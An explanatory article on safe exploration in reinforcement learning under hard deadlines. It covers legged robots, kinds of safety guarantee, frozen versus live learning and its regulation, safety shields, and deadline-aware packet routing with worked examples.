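# Safe exploration under hard deadlines: how time limits what a learning system may try

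## Why deadlines and exploration conflict

Safe exploration is the part of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. Exploration means trying an action whose effect is not well known in order to learn from the result, and some of those actions turn out badly. In aircraft, robots, industrial plants and medical devices, the system must also act on time, since a late steering command, for example, can do as much harm as a wrong one. Deadlines conflict with safe exploration because most ways of making a trial safer (checking it, simulating it beforehand, waiting to see what the last one did) take time.

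In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) had a 60-kilogram four-legged robot learn to walk on the floor by itself without falling. All its learned weights began at zero, and it started from an upright stance, from which it could easily topple. It moved at 0.1 metres per second after about ten minutes and 0.3 after forty, and a whole trial lasted almost an hour. It never fell in five trials. The researchers also tested the robot on a whiteboard smeared with machine lubricant, the most ice-like surface in their experiments. There it struggled at first to keep contact with the ground, then learned to slide forward with its body level.

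The researchers rewarded the robot for speed and penalised it for tilting, with a limit of about 10 degrees either way. The weight on speed was 1 − Δ, where Δ is the sum of the squared ratios of each estimated tilt to its limit, capped at 1. If sideways tilt is at half its limit and there is no other tilt, Δ is 0.25 and the weight on speed is 0.75. At the limit, the weight is zero. When the researchers rewarded speed alone in simulation, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and broke the limit with an estimated probability of 0.85. It ended at about 0.6 metres per second with either reward. Two other methods that also kept the tilt within bounds ended at about half that speed, so the speed lost to safety depended heavily on how the designers enforced the tilt limit.

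### Learning by trial

The robot learns by reinforcement learning. At each step, the learner observes a state (for a walking robot, perhaps its joint angles and body tilt), picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that rates what happened. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … for some γ between 0 and 1.

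Such a learner has to explore because it sees only the reward for the action it took. Suppose the robot has found a shuffle that moves it at 0.1 metres per second. It can't tell from its experience whether a longer step would triple its speed or tip it over, so it has to take one to find out.

Under epsilon-greedy, the simplest exploration rule, the learner picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that has looked best so far. A robot that sends 50 commands a second with ε = 0.05 sends 2.5 random commands a second, or 9,000 an hour. If one random command in a thousand knocks the robot over, it falls nine times an hour. Designers of walking robots therefore tend to make exploration smoother. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong varied the controller's parameters once per episode instead of randomizing individual commands.

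A robot that can already walk may still fall often as it keeps learning. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a deliberately fragile trotting policy in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning without protection averaged 14.25 falls or other mechanical failures per training run. Adding a recovery policy that stepped in when the robot leaned too far reduced the average to 7.5, and also restricting how much of the network could change reduced it to zero. For jumping, fine-tuning without protection averaged 69 failures per run.

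The conflict predates modern reinforcement learning. In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described a problem he called dual control. A controller with incomplete information about a system must act well on the information it has and also probe the system so that it can act better later, but a good probe may be a poor action. Feldbaum showed that an optimal balance exists in principle and that dynamic programming can find it. In practice the calculation is often far too large, so engineers have used approximations ever since.

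### Hard deadlines and worst-case time

Engineers classify deadlines by what happens when a system misses them. Missing a hard deadline counts as a system failure, however good the late result is. For example, a pacemaker that delivers its pulse too late has failed. A result that misses a firm deadline is worthless, but an occasional miss is acceptable, as when a machine on an assembly line misses one part and a worker takes it off the belt. A result that misses a soft deadline loses value the later it arrives, like a delayed video frame.

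Whether a system can always meet a hard deadline depends on its worst-case time, the longest a step can take. Its typical time can be badly misleading. For example, a robot might have to sense, decide and send a command every 20 milliseconds, a fixed interval called its control period. If its program takes 12 milliseconds on a typical step but 25 on one step in ten thousand, then at 50 commands a second it misses a deadline about every 200 seconds. A faster computer may help, or it may shorten the ordinary steps and leave the rare slow one nearly as slow as before.

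*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives control periods ranging from milliseconds for a physical robot to minutes for a building's heating and cooling. It notes that a system learning in real time cannot speed up the world to collect more data or slow it down to get more time to compute.

Textbook reinforcement learning avoids the second problem by assuming that the environment waits for each decision. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Finding the Time to Think*. Their environment moves on at fixed intervals and takes whatever command is ready, or a default such as doing nothing. They tested this on games including Pac-Man, with a planner that finds better moves the longer it searches. But the ghosts keep moving during the search, so the maze has changed by the time a deeper plan is ready. In all five games they tested, a small network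 that chose how long to search in each situation did better than any fixed search length.

### Five ways in which time limits exploration

A learner can run short of time in at least five ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The most immediate reason for the conflict is that the next command may be due before the learning system has chosen it. In *RT-HCP*, El Asri, Laiche and colleagues (2025) had learning programs swing up and balance a motor-driven pendulum, with a command due every 20 milliseconds. On the real machine, four methods took on average 16, 36, 47 and 156 milliseconds to reach a decision, so only the fastest could choose each command within the period. The other three had to plan commands in batches and carry out one batch while computing the next. The slowest needed batches of at least eight and never got the pendulum upright, although it predicted the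 pendulum's motion better than the 47-millisecond method did. The remedy in this case is to compute less per command or to compute in advance.

Recovery takes time too. If a robot's tilt is growing by 40 degrees a second and it has 8 degrees left before it can no longer catch itself, it has a fifth of a second to detect the problem, choose a response and act. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) identified the states in which their robot was close to falling but could still recover, and switched to a recovery policy in those states. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of training on hardware. Some falls can't be prevented, and *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system for humanoid robots that detects these early and acts to limit the damage. Allowing time for recovery leaves less room for exploration, because the learner must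 hand over control, often to a simpler, verified backup controller, while conditions still look fairly normal.

The whole task may also have a deadline, which a system can miss even if every step is on time. A drone on an inspection flight must land before its battery runs out, so each minute it spends on an untried route leaves less time for the flight home. Muppidi and colleagues built this pressure into timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, where the board doesn't change while the program thinks, but every simulation uses up time on its clock. It helps to budget time across the whole task, with more for the decisions that matter most.

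The time for learning can also run out. El Asri and colleagues gave each method 200,000 training steps, a little over an hour at 20 milliseconds a step. The method that took 36 milliseconds to decide learned the task in 20 minutes, while the one that took 16 milliseconds, within the control period, needed 53 minutes. In a half-hour session, the faster-deciding method would have learned too little. The curves come from a single training run per method, so the order is more reliable than the exact times. A learner in this position needs more informative trials or a better starting point from simulation.

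Finally, harm may appear only after a delay. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists delays in sensors, actuators and rewards among its nine obstacles, along with limited samples and constraints that the system should never or rarely violate. If a learner adjusts a drug dose every hour and a bad dose causes a reaction a day later, it will have given about two dozen doses before the first sign of trouble. Faster computation would not help, so the learner has to wait or find an earlier warning sign.

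The remedies also interfere with each other. A batch of eight stored commands lasts 160 milliseconds, but during that time the controller does not react to the pendulum's motion, and recovery requires it to react. If the dosing program waits a full day after each trial, it can run 30 trials in a month instead of 720.

### Three promises about safety

People who call a learning system safe may be promising different things. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), distinguishes three levels of safety. Let c be a number that is positive whenever the system is beyond a safety limit, and call each such breach a violation.

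- No violation ever: c ≤ 0 at every step.
- Violations only with small probability: the chance that c ≤ 0 is at least p, with p close to 1.
- Violations merely discouraged: the designer adds a penalty to the reward, or requires the average total of c over a run to stay below some threshold d.

A probabilistic safety guarantee can apply to each step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues state it for each step. If a robot stays within its limits with probability 0.9999 at every step, and the steps are assumed independent for simplicity, then at 50 steps a second, one minute is 3,000 steps. The chance of a minute without any violation is 0.9999 to the power 3,000, or about 74 percent, so roughly one minute in four contains a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the probability that the system stays safe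 from start to finish to be at least 1 − δ, which is a more useful figure for someone standing next to the robot.

The most common safety limit in reinforcement learning is a limit on the average, which is also the easiest to misread. A policy that violates the limit for one step in each of a hundred runs averages one violating step per run, and so does a policy that completes 99 runs cleanly and spends a hundred steps in violation in the other. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) points out that a policy with a small average cost can still have a real chance of an unsafe run. To address the same weakness, *Safe Score Matching* (2026) replaces the average with a limit at every step.

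Mestres and colleagues note that a suitably chosen average limit can imply a probability limit, though the two remain different requirements. Every run with a violation contains at least one violating step, so if runs average at most 0.01 violating steps, at most 1 percent of them contain a violation. But the second policy above already meets the 1 percent limit, with an average a hundred times too high for this test. A designer who uses the average to enforce the probability limit may therefore rule out acceptable policies and the exploration they allow.

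*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that the average cost of every policy the learner runs during training stays under the limit. A single run may still exceed the limit, although "with high probability" sounds like a promise about individual runs. Probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees, which bound the error in what the learner has learned, need the same care about what the probability covers.

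A record without failures is weaker than any of these guarantees. The four-legged robot completed five trials without a fall, but a robot with a 40 percent chance of falling in each trial would also do that about 8 percent of the time. The simulations provide stronger evidence, with one violation in 50,000 steps, but that count only describes what happened under the simulated conditions.

How strong a safety guarantee a system needs depends on how much risk people will accept. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and notes that no system is perfectly safe. An occasional stumble may be acceptable in a laboratory with a padded floor but not in a hospital corridor. The guarantee also has to cover the right period. Yang and colleagues want the limits to hold throughout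 training as well as at the end, which is the only sensible requirement for a machine that learns while in service.

All three promises, including "no violation ever", rest on assumptions about the system. Brunke and colleagues say that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure the designer builds into the problem. Yang and colleagues assume that their model of the robot's motion is wrong by no more than a known amount. Mestres and colleagues prove their bounds but acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid and a small drone do not meet some of the conditions. For Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, the important assumption is that the robot's balance responds gently to small changes in how it moves. A heavy four-legged robot comes close enough to meeting this assumption, but a simulated one-legged hopper does not. Under the same rule, the hopper went farther and tilted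 less than under the standard reward, but the rule could no longer guarantee that it would not fall.

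## Deciding whether the system should learn in operation

A safety guarantee depends on assumptions about the machine and its policy, and a system that learns in service keeps changing its policy. The designer therefore has to decide early whether to allow learning in service. One option is to train the policy in a simulator and freeze it before the system enters service. Another is staged learning, in which the policy stays fixed while the system works and engineers use its data to retrain the policy elsewhere. They approve the new version before installing it. A third option is live learning, in which the system changes its own policy while it works.

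A driverless warehouse cart might travel at 3 metres per second and have to stop for people. Once it brakes, it needs at least v²/(2μg) metres of level floor to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and floor, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. That distance is 0.57 metres on dry concrete with μ = 0.8 and 1.53 metres on a wet floor with μ = 0.3.

### Frozen, staged and live learning

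A frozen policy does all its exploring in the simulator, where a crash does no damage. Freezing also makes deadlines easier to guarantee. The cart's computer runs the same program in every control period, so engineers can establish its worst-case running time before the cart enters service. A system that learns in operation must also compute its updates without delaying the next command.

A frozen policy can still fail if the simulator was wrong or the warehouse changes. It can cope with wet floors if its training included them, for instance by slowing down when the wheels slip. If it didn't, and the policy starts braking too late, at 0.6 metres from an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle and repeat the mistake, because it no longer learns.

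Staged learning can correct such a mistake without putting an untested policy into operation. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who wants an "outer loop" around learned components to detect new situations, collect data on them, then retrain and revalidate.

Retraining the system offline delays its response to change. If the operator needs two weeks to collect data, one to retrain and three to test, the carts run on the old policy for six weeks after a change, though the operator can slow them down in the meantime. The data also show only the results of actions the old policy chose. If the cart always brakes 1.5 metres out, its logs contain nothing about braking at 1 metre. Someone has to try that deliberately, and the National Academies committee on safety-critical machine learning notes that collecting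 such data safely may require a special test range or a detailed simulator.

Live learning adapts fastest and reduces the risk of an outdated policy. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's robot, for example, was walking within about ten minutes of training. But the system explores on the real machine, possibly among people. Daneshmand and colleagues found that a walking robot may fall repeatedly as it learns without protection. Designers can pair a live learner with a backup controller, as in the Real-DRL experiments on a four-legged robot.

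Even live learning is too slow for some changes. The cart needs several stops on a wet patch to learn anything about it, and it makes the first of them under the old policy, so it could slide into someone before it adapts. Live learning helps most with a change that lasts much longer than the learning takes but would cause harm before a staged update could arrive.

A rough calculation shows how much output that speed could save. Suppose a new floor coating cuts the carts' output by 10 percent until the policy adapts, which takes 2 days with live learning and 42 with a staged update. Live learning then avoids 40 days of reduced output, equal to four days' normal output. If the warehouse sees one such change a year, the gain is about 1 percent of annual output, which the operator has to weigh against the added risk.

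### The gap between simulator and reality

The main argument for learning on the real system is that no simulator matches it exactly. A simulator may use the wrong value for the friction of the floor or the weight of the load. It may leave out sensor delays or the flexing of the frame. Even a simulator that starts out accurate may become wrong as the tyres wear.

Small simulator errors can add up over many steps. Suppose the simulator's probability for any event at the next step is always off by at most ε. Then for a fixed policy, the real probability of a violation within H steps can exceed the simulated one by as much as 1 − (1 − ε)^H. With ε = 0.0001 and 50 steps a second, a policy that never violates a limit in simulation could still violate one in about 26 percent of real one-minute runs. Guaranteeing a rate below 1 percent would require an ε of about 0.000003 or less. These figures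 are for the worst case, and many errors don't affect safety, but an engineer can't tell which ones do from the simulation alone.

Training tends to make the problem worse because it selects policies that score well in the simulator, including those that do so only through the simulator's errors. If 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring policy will, on average, score about 2.5 points too high.

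Engineers can narrow the gap by measuring the real machine and correcting the simulator. They can also vary the uncertain values during training, so that the policy learns to handle the whole range. But a cart that must handle any friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.8, and cannot tell how slippery the floor is, has to assume the lowest value. To stop within the same 0.57 metres, it can travel at only 1.8 metres per second, even if 95 percent of the floor is dry. The National Academies committee likewise warns that one robust model meant to cover all conditions may be extremely conservative and so perform poorly.

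The simulation gap is a reason to use real data, but staged learning does that too. The gap is a reason for live learning only where the policy has to change before engineers could retrain and test it.

### When the approved system is no longer the one in service

The main argument against live learning is that the system in service is no longer the one that somebody approved. Suppose engineers want 3,000 clean stops before they trust a version of the cart's policy. If the cart revises the policy after every 100 stops, it will be on its thirty-first version by the time it has made 3,000. A fleet of 200 carts that learn separately soon has 200 different policies, and after an accident an investigator has to establish which one was running.

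The standard of evidence is also very high. In a webinar that Frueh reports on, George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for an error rate of about one in a billion. An error rate of 3 percent is thirty million times higher. A learner that met the stricter standard could fall below it after a single bad update, and a short test afterwards would probably not detect the loss.

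A defender of live learning can reply that a frozen policy can still behave differently when its surroundings change. Engineers approved the cart's policy for a particular floor, and once the floor changes, the policy is running in conditions they did not approve. This is a good reason to monitor and update a frozen policy, but a weaker reason for live learning in a warehouse, where the operator can slow or park the carts while engineers work. The argument is stronger for an aircraft in flight, which can't be parked.

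Engineers might also approve the limits on the learner instead of each policy. If a backup controller prevents violations whatever the learner commands, the learner's policy can change freely. The safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough, then depends on the backup controller acting in time in every state the learner can reach. It also depends on the backup controller's model of the machine, which can go out of date, for example when a wet floor lengthens the stopping distance.

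### Adapting within tested limits

There are options between a fixed policy and an unrestricted learner. The National Academies committee's research agenda calls for methods that combine robustness with real-time adaptation. The committee expects mixing several models, or switching between them, to perform better than using a single robust model.

The cart could carry one policy for dry floors and one for wet floors, with a fixed rule that picks between them from measured wheel slip. If 95 percent of its route is dry, it covers a kilometre in about 344 seconds, against 556 for a cart that always travels at 1.8 metres per second. Neither the policies nor the rule changes in service, so engineers can test them all beforehand. The rule needs the closest attention because a cart that takes 0.2 seconds to detect slipping at 3 metres per second travels 0.6 metres in that time. The cart must therefore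 slow down before it reaches places that are likely to be wet.

A system can also adjust a few numbers during operation and keep the rest fixed. The committee describes this for calibration, which corrects how confident a model is in its predictions. Some calibration formulas have only two adjustable numbers and need very little data. Engineers can let the system tune these in service if it soon learns whether its predictions were right. A self-driving car, for example, can detect within seconds where a pedestrian went. Two numbers that can move only within tested ranges are far easier to check than thousands of changing weights.

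The committee presents real-time adaptation as a research topic that still needs new algorithms and theory. It also wants better methods for managing change over a system's life, because a small change to the training data, the model or its surroundings can have a very large effect on behaviour.

### What operators do

A recent industrial deployment took the cautious approach. In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning controllers were running a core process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses chemicals called amines to absorb acid gases from natural gas, then heats the amines with steam so they can be reused.

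Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, trained the controllers in it and evaluated their reliability there. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core process. It also connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the plant's interlocks remained intact. Interlocks are automatic protections that act whatever the controller commands, for example by shutting a valve when pressure passes a limit.

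In the initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and around 5 percent less power. The process also ran more steadily, and operators had to intervene much less often. These figures come from the supplier, Yokogawa, which had not yet finished a detailed evaluation. It gave no comparison period, so it is hard to know how much of the saving came from the controllers and how much from other causes, such as a change in the incoming gas.

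Yokogawa says this type of controller has some ability to handle situations it has not encountered before. A frozen policy can also have that ability if its training was varied enough. The company describes training in the simulator and describes no training after commissioning. Fadhili is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can work in a large plant, but it does not show whether learning during operation would work there.

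An older installation comes closer to staged learning. At a plant run by ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, Yokogawa modified the control model using records of the controller's behaviour and ENEOS's data analyses. The revised controller then operated two valves for a year, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa first reported that run in 2023, and the controller has since become a routine part of the plant's operations.

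### What regulators allow

Aviation regulators accept frozen policies more readily than live learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this distinction one of its guiding principles. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024), first released in August 2024, calls systems that stay fixed in service "learned AI" and those that keep changing "learning AI".

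The designer of a learned AI system shows that it is safe before it enters service and monitors it afterwards. The designer may record data in flight and retrain the system, but every new version has to go through safety assurance, and the FAA acknowledges that this limits how often the system can be updated. The standards already include one learned system, ACAS X, the latest generation of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Engineers developed its risk models with machine learning and compute them before flight, and the aircraft does not revise them after an encounter.

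Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI separately, so the designer has to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification. It also proposes gaining experience with AI first in experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk than on passenger flights.

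The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's stricter guidance of March 2024 covers only models that engineers freeze before approval, and leaves out online learning and reinforcement learning. For now, the agency also rules out machine learning at the two highest levels of criticality for aircraft, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

A draft successor, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August, covers reinforcement learning and automation with little or no human involvement. Engineers can train a policy by trial and error and freeze it before approval, so including reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in operation. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the draft's opening chapters, EASA also provides for "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. In a typical shadow trial, a new policy receives live sensor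 data while the old one stays in control. Engineers can see what the new policy would have commanded, but not what would have happened as a result.

Formal rules are further behind. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not issued its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

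The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A provider must normally have such a system assessed again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

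Aircraft makers can't simply rely on the allowance for changes fixed in advance. The Act applies to aviation mainly through Article 108, which requires aviation rules to take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. That section includes Article 15 but not Article 43, which contains the allowance. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the same section.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks they expect. Once the FDA has authorized the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The agency's final guidance, issued in December 2024, allows both automatic and manual updates, but the agency wants the changes to be specific enough for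 the manufacturer to verify.

A plan for a drug-dosing program might allow retraining every three months on new patient data if the inputs and maximum dose stay the same and each version passes a fixed test. Such a plan could hardly cover a program that may change in whatever way earns the most reward, because nobody could describe that change in advance.

### Questions that settle the choice

A designer can usually make this decision by asking five questions about each change the system is likely to face. For the warehouse cart, the changes are worn tyres, wet patches and an occasional new floor coating.

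- **Does the change last longer than an update takes?** Tyres wear over months, so a six-week staged update can keep up. A wet patch may dry within the hour, before either staged or live learning has achieved much.
- **Can engineers prepare for it?** They know that floors get wet, so they can train and test a policy for wet floors in advance. They can't predict every new coating, but the warehouse manager can warn them before ordering one.
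- **What does waiting cost?** The carts can run at 1.8 metres per second until the update arrives. That costs output, but nobody gets hurt.
- **Can a backup controller recover from a bad action in time?** It can if it knows how slippery the floor is. After a change of coating, it may not.
- **Can the people responsible for approval check the changes?** They can check two policies and a switch. They would find it much harder to check 200 carts that each learn separately.

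The cart should therefore switch between frozen policies and receive staged updates. The case for live learning would be stronger if the floor changed unpredictably every few days, if the cart could not slow down, and if the backup controller could measure friction independently.

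## Working out which actions a deadline permits

Live learning and deliberate test runs both involve trying actions on a real system, where a trial that takes too long can make the whole task late. The learner therefore needs a rule for which actions it can afford to try. It may try an action only if it could still finish on time with the worst possible delays, both during the action and afterwards:

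w + W ≤ T

Here w is the action's worst-case time, W is the shortest worst-case time from the resulting state to the goal, and T is the time left.

A learner may try an action only if the longest time it could take, plus the longest time needed to finish afterwards, fits within the time left. Suppose an inspection drone has 12 minutes of battery left and could try a new detour. The detour takes at most 4 minutes and the flight home from its far end at most 7, so the drone may try it. With 10 minutes left, the detour is not permitted, even if it usually takes one minute. Typical times matter only when the learner chooses among the permitted actions. The same rule works for packets in a network or jobs on a processor.

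The rule also always permits at least one action until the learner reaches the goal, because an action that passes the test leaves at least time W, which is enough for the next step of the shortest worst-case route. In *Hard-Real-Time Routing in Probabilistic Graphs to Minimize Expected Delay*, Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2023) call a road or network link that passes the test a safe edge. They prove that their method, which uses only safe edges, always gets a traveller to the destination on time if some route could guarantee that at the start.

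In their example, a driver has 60 minutes to reach an airport and can start on either of two roads. Both take 20 minutes on average and 30 at most. The driver can then take a direct road that takes 30 minutes or a back route that averages 10 but can take 50. The back route is therefore permitted only if the starting road took 10 minutes or less. One starting road takes either 15 or 30 minutes, so it never leaves enough time for the back route, and the trip averages 50 minutes. The other takes 10 or 30 with equal probability, so the back route is permitted half the time and the trip averages 40. The two starting roads have the same average and worst case, so the driver has to learn more about their delays to see which is better.

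### Removing unsafe actions before the learner chooses

A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from the list a learner chooses from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from a safety requirement and a rough model of the environment. The learner can use almost any algorithm, because the shield changes only the list of actions.

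The calculation treats the task as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows. A program finds every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of those states.

One example is a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the outflow may stop. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once the controller opens it, which could add 6 litres. In the model, any level above 99 litres is too full, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing a shield took less than a second. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a software tool, extends the approach to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. It stores the shields as compact decision trees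 and can pass them straight to a reinforcement learner.

A shield can speed up learning, because the learner wastes no trials on actions that end in failure. In Alshiekh and colleagues' simulations, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and for the water tank they found the best policy much sooner. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the learner's performance. But a shield lowers performance when it has to remove the fastest action.

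### A packet network, link by link

*Adaptive Routing with Guaranteed Delay Bounds using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak Seetanadi, Maggio and Årzén, 2020) applies the time-left rule to a small network. Packets travel from node i to node t, either directly or through x, y and z. Each link has a typical delay and a worst-case delay, as in the networks Baruah studied in *Rapid Routing with Guaranteed Delay Bounds* (2019). The learner is given only the worst-case delays and has to learn the typical ones by sending packets.

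| Link | Typical delay | Worst-case delay | Worst case to t by this link |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| i → x | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| i → t | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| x → t | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| x → y | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| x → z | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| y → t | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| z → t | 1 | 15 | 15 |

The last column comes from Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Working back from t with the worst-case delays, it finds that x and y are each 10 units from t, z is 15 and i is 20. The figure for a link is its worst-case delay plus the distance from the node at its far end to t. For x → z, that is 15 + 15 = 30. The program calculates these figures once, before it sends any packets.

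At each node, the program subtracts the time the packet has used from the deadline and removes every link whose last-column figure exceeds what is left. The learner then applies the epsilon-greedy rule to the remaining links, so it mostly picks the one with the highest estimated value. A packet earns a reward only on arrival, equal to the time it has saved against the deadline. After each hop, the learner updates its estimate Q for the link it used:

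Q ← Q + α(R + γQ′ − Q)

R is the reward, Q′ is the highest value at the next node, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose the deadline is 25 and all estimates start at zero. Both links from i are permitted, and the learner happens to choose i → x. The hop takes 4 units, leaving 21. That rules out x → z, which could need 30, but permits x → y and x → t. The learner picks x → t, which takes 8 units this time, so the packet arrives after 12 units and earns 13. With α = 0.5, the estimate for x → t rises to 6.5. The estimate for i → x stays at zero until another packet takes that link and the learner updates the estimate using the new value from x.

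For their first experiment, Nayak Seetanadi and colleagues fixed every delay at its typical value and sent 1,000 packets for each deadline.

| Deadline | Fastest permitted route | Its delay | Learner's average delay |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 15 | none | – | – |
| 20 | i → x → t | 14 | 14 |
| 25 and 30 | i → x → y → t | 10 | 10.24 and 10.22 |
| 35 and 40 | i → x → z → t | 6 | 6.64 and 6.55 |

A deadline of 15 is infeasible because no route from i can guarantee less than 20. With a deadline of 20, the packet must start with i → x. It reaches x with 16 units left, enough only for x → t, so the learner has nothing to explore and every packet takes 14. With a deadline of 25, the packet has 21 left at x, and x → y just fits. With 30, it has 26 left, which is 4 less than x → z could need. With 35, it has 31 left, which is enough for x → z and opens the route that takes only 6. The last two columns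 differ slightly because the learner tries slower routes.

The choice at x depends on how long the first hop took. With a deadline of 25, x → y is allowed only if the packet reaches x within 5 units. If the first hop takes 6, the packet has 19 units left and has to take x → t. With a deadline of 40, even the slowest first hop leaves 30 units, so the rule excludes nothing.

A learner that chooses at each node can also use routes that a designer could not fix in advance. The route through y could take 30 units, too long for a deadline of 25, so the fastest fixed route would be the direct link at 12. The learner can use the route through y and average about 10, because it can still switch to x → t after a slow first hop.

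### Congestion and random delays

In the second experiment, the link from i to x became congested after 40 packets, and its delay rose from 4 to 10. For deadlines of 25 or more, the learner switched to the direct link, with a delay of 12. With a deadline of 20, it could not use the direct link, which could take 25. Every packet still had to go through x, so the total delay rose from 14 to 20, exactly the deadline.

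Nayak Seetanadi and colleagues compared the learner with Baruah's earlier approach, which computes routing tables in advance from typical delays. These tables also kept every packet within its deadline, but they did not adapt. With a deadline of 25, they would still send packets to x. If the hop to x was slow, the deadline would permit only x → t from there, for a total delay of 20.

The researchers then drew each delay at random between zero and the link's worst case. Ordinary reinforcement learning missed deadlines because it explored links that could take too long. The shielded learner missed none, and its average delay was between 9.1 and 10.3 at every deadline, about the same as the ordinary learner's. Shielding added little delay because the route through x straight to t had both the lowest average delay and the lowest worst case. With a deadline of 40, the precomputed tables gave an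 average delay of 18.6 because they still prioritised the route through z, which was no longer fast.

The shielded learner also met every deadline in random networks of up to about 500 nodes. These results confirm that the program applies the rule correctly, but they don't show whether delays in a real network would stay within the stated worst case, because the simulator never produced a delay above it.

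Agrawal and colleagues found that this learner keeps one value per link, however much time is left, so values learned under one deadline can lead to a worse route under another. In their test network, a learner trained with a deadline of 80 and then given a deadline of 65 chose a route averaging 40, when another permitted route averaged 36.7. It still arrived on time, because the shield doesn't depend on the learned values. Their own learner keeps a separate value for each amount of time left. In the seven-link network with a deadline of 25, that would mean up to 182 values instead of seven.

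### Rewarding punctuality instead

A designer who has no reliable worst-case times can try to use the reward to train the system to meet deadlines. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rewarding speed is not the same as rewarding punctuality. Suppose one route always takes 9 minutes, while another takes 5 minutes nine times in ten and 20 minutes otherwise. The second is faster on average, at 6.5 minutes, but it misses a 10-minute deadline one time in ten.

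Liu and colleagues give every on-time arrival the same total reward. The learner earns small rewards for progress, because otherwise it might never find the goal. After it arrives, the program takes those rewards back in instalments, so arriving early earns nothing extra. The state includes the time left, the rewards so far and whether the learner has reached the goal. Liu and colleagues call this formulation an R-MDP, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

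They tested it on two simulated tasks, turning a motor to a target position and controlling the orientation of a rigid body, such as a satellite, each with a region to avoid. With a deadline of 15 steps, the motor controller reached its target safely and on time in 86.5 percent of tests, compared with 76.1 percent under a reward that favoured speed. With 30 steps, it succeeded almost every time under either reward. The orientation task was harder, and the success rates at 15 steps were 62.7 and 54.0 percent. The choice of reward therefore mattered most when the deadline was tight, but the controller still failed often even with the better reward.

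The method has a PAC guarantee when combined with a suitable learning algorithm. For example, the guarantee can be that, with 95 percent confidence, the policy's chance of being on time is within 5 percentage points of the best achievable. If the best policy is on time in 90 percent of runs, the learned one could still be late in 15 percent. The guarantee also allows missed deadlines during training, because the learner has no shield and learns what is too slow by being late. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a system with a hard deadline. A designer who has worst-case times can combine the two ideas, as Agrawal and colleagues do, by including the time left in the state and permitting only safe edges.

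### Keeping sensor data fresh

Some deadlines recur indefinitely. A factory controller, for example, may need data from every sensor to stay below a certain age. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (Zhang and Mo, July 2026) describes a scheduler that divides a shared wireless link among sensors in each time slot. It learns which division works best while keeping every sensor's data within its age limit.

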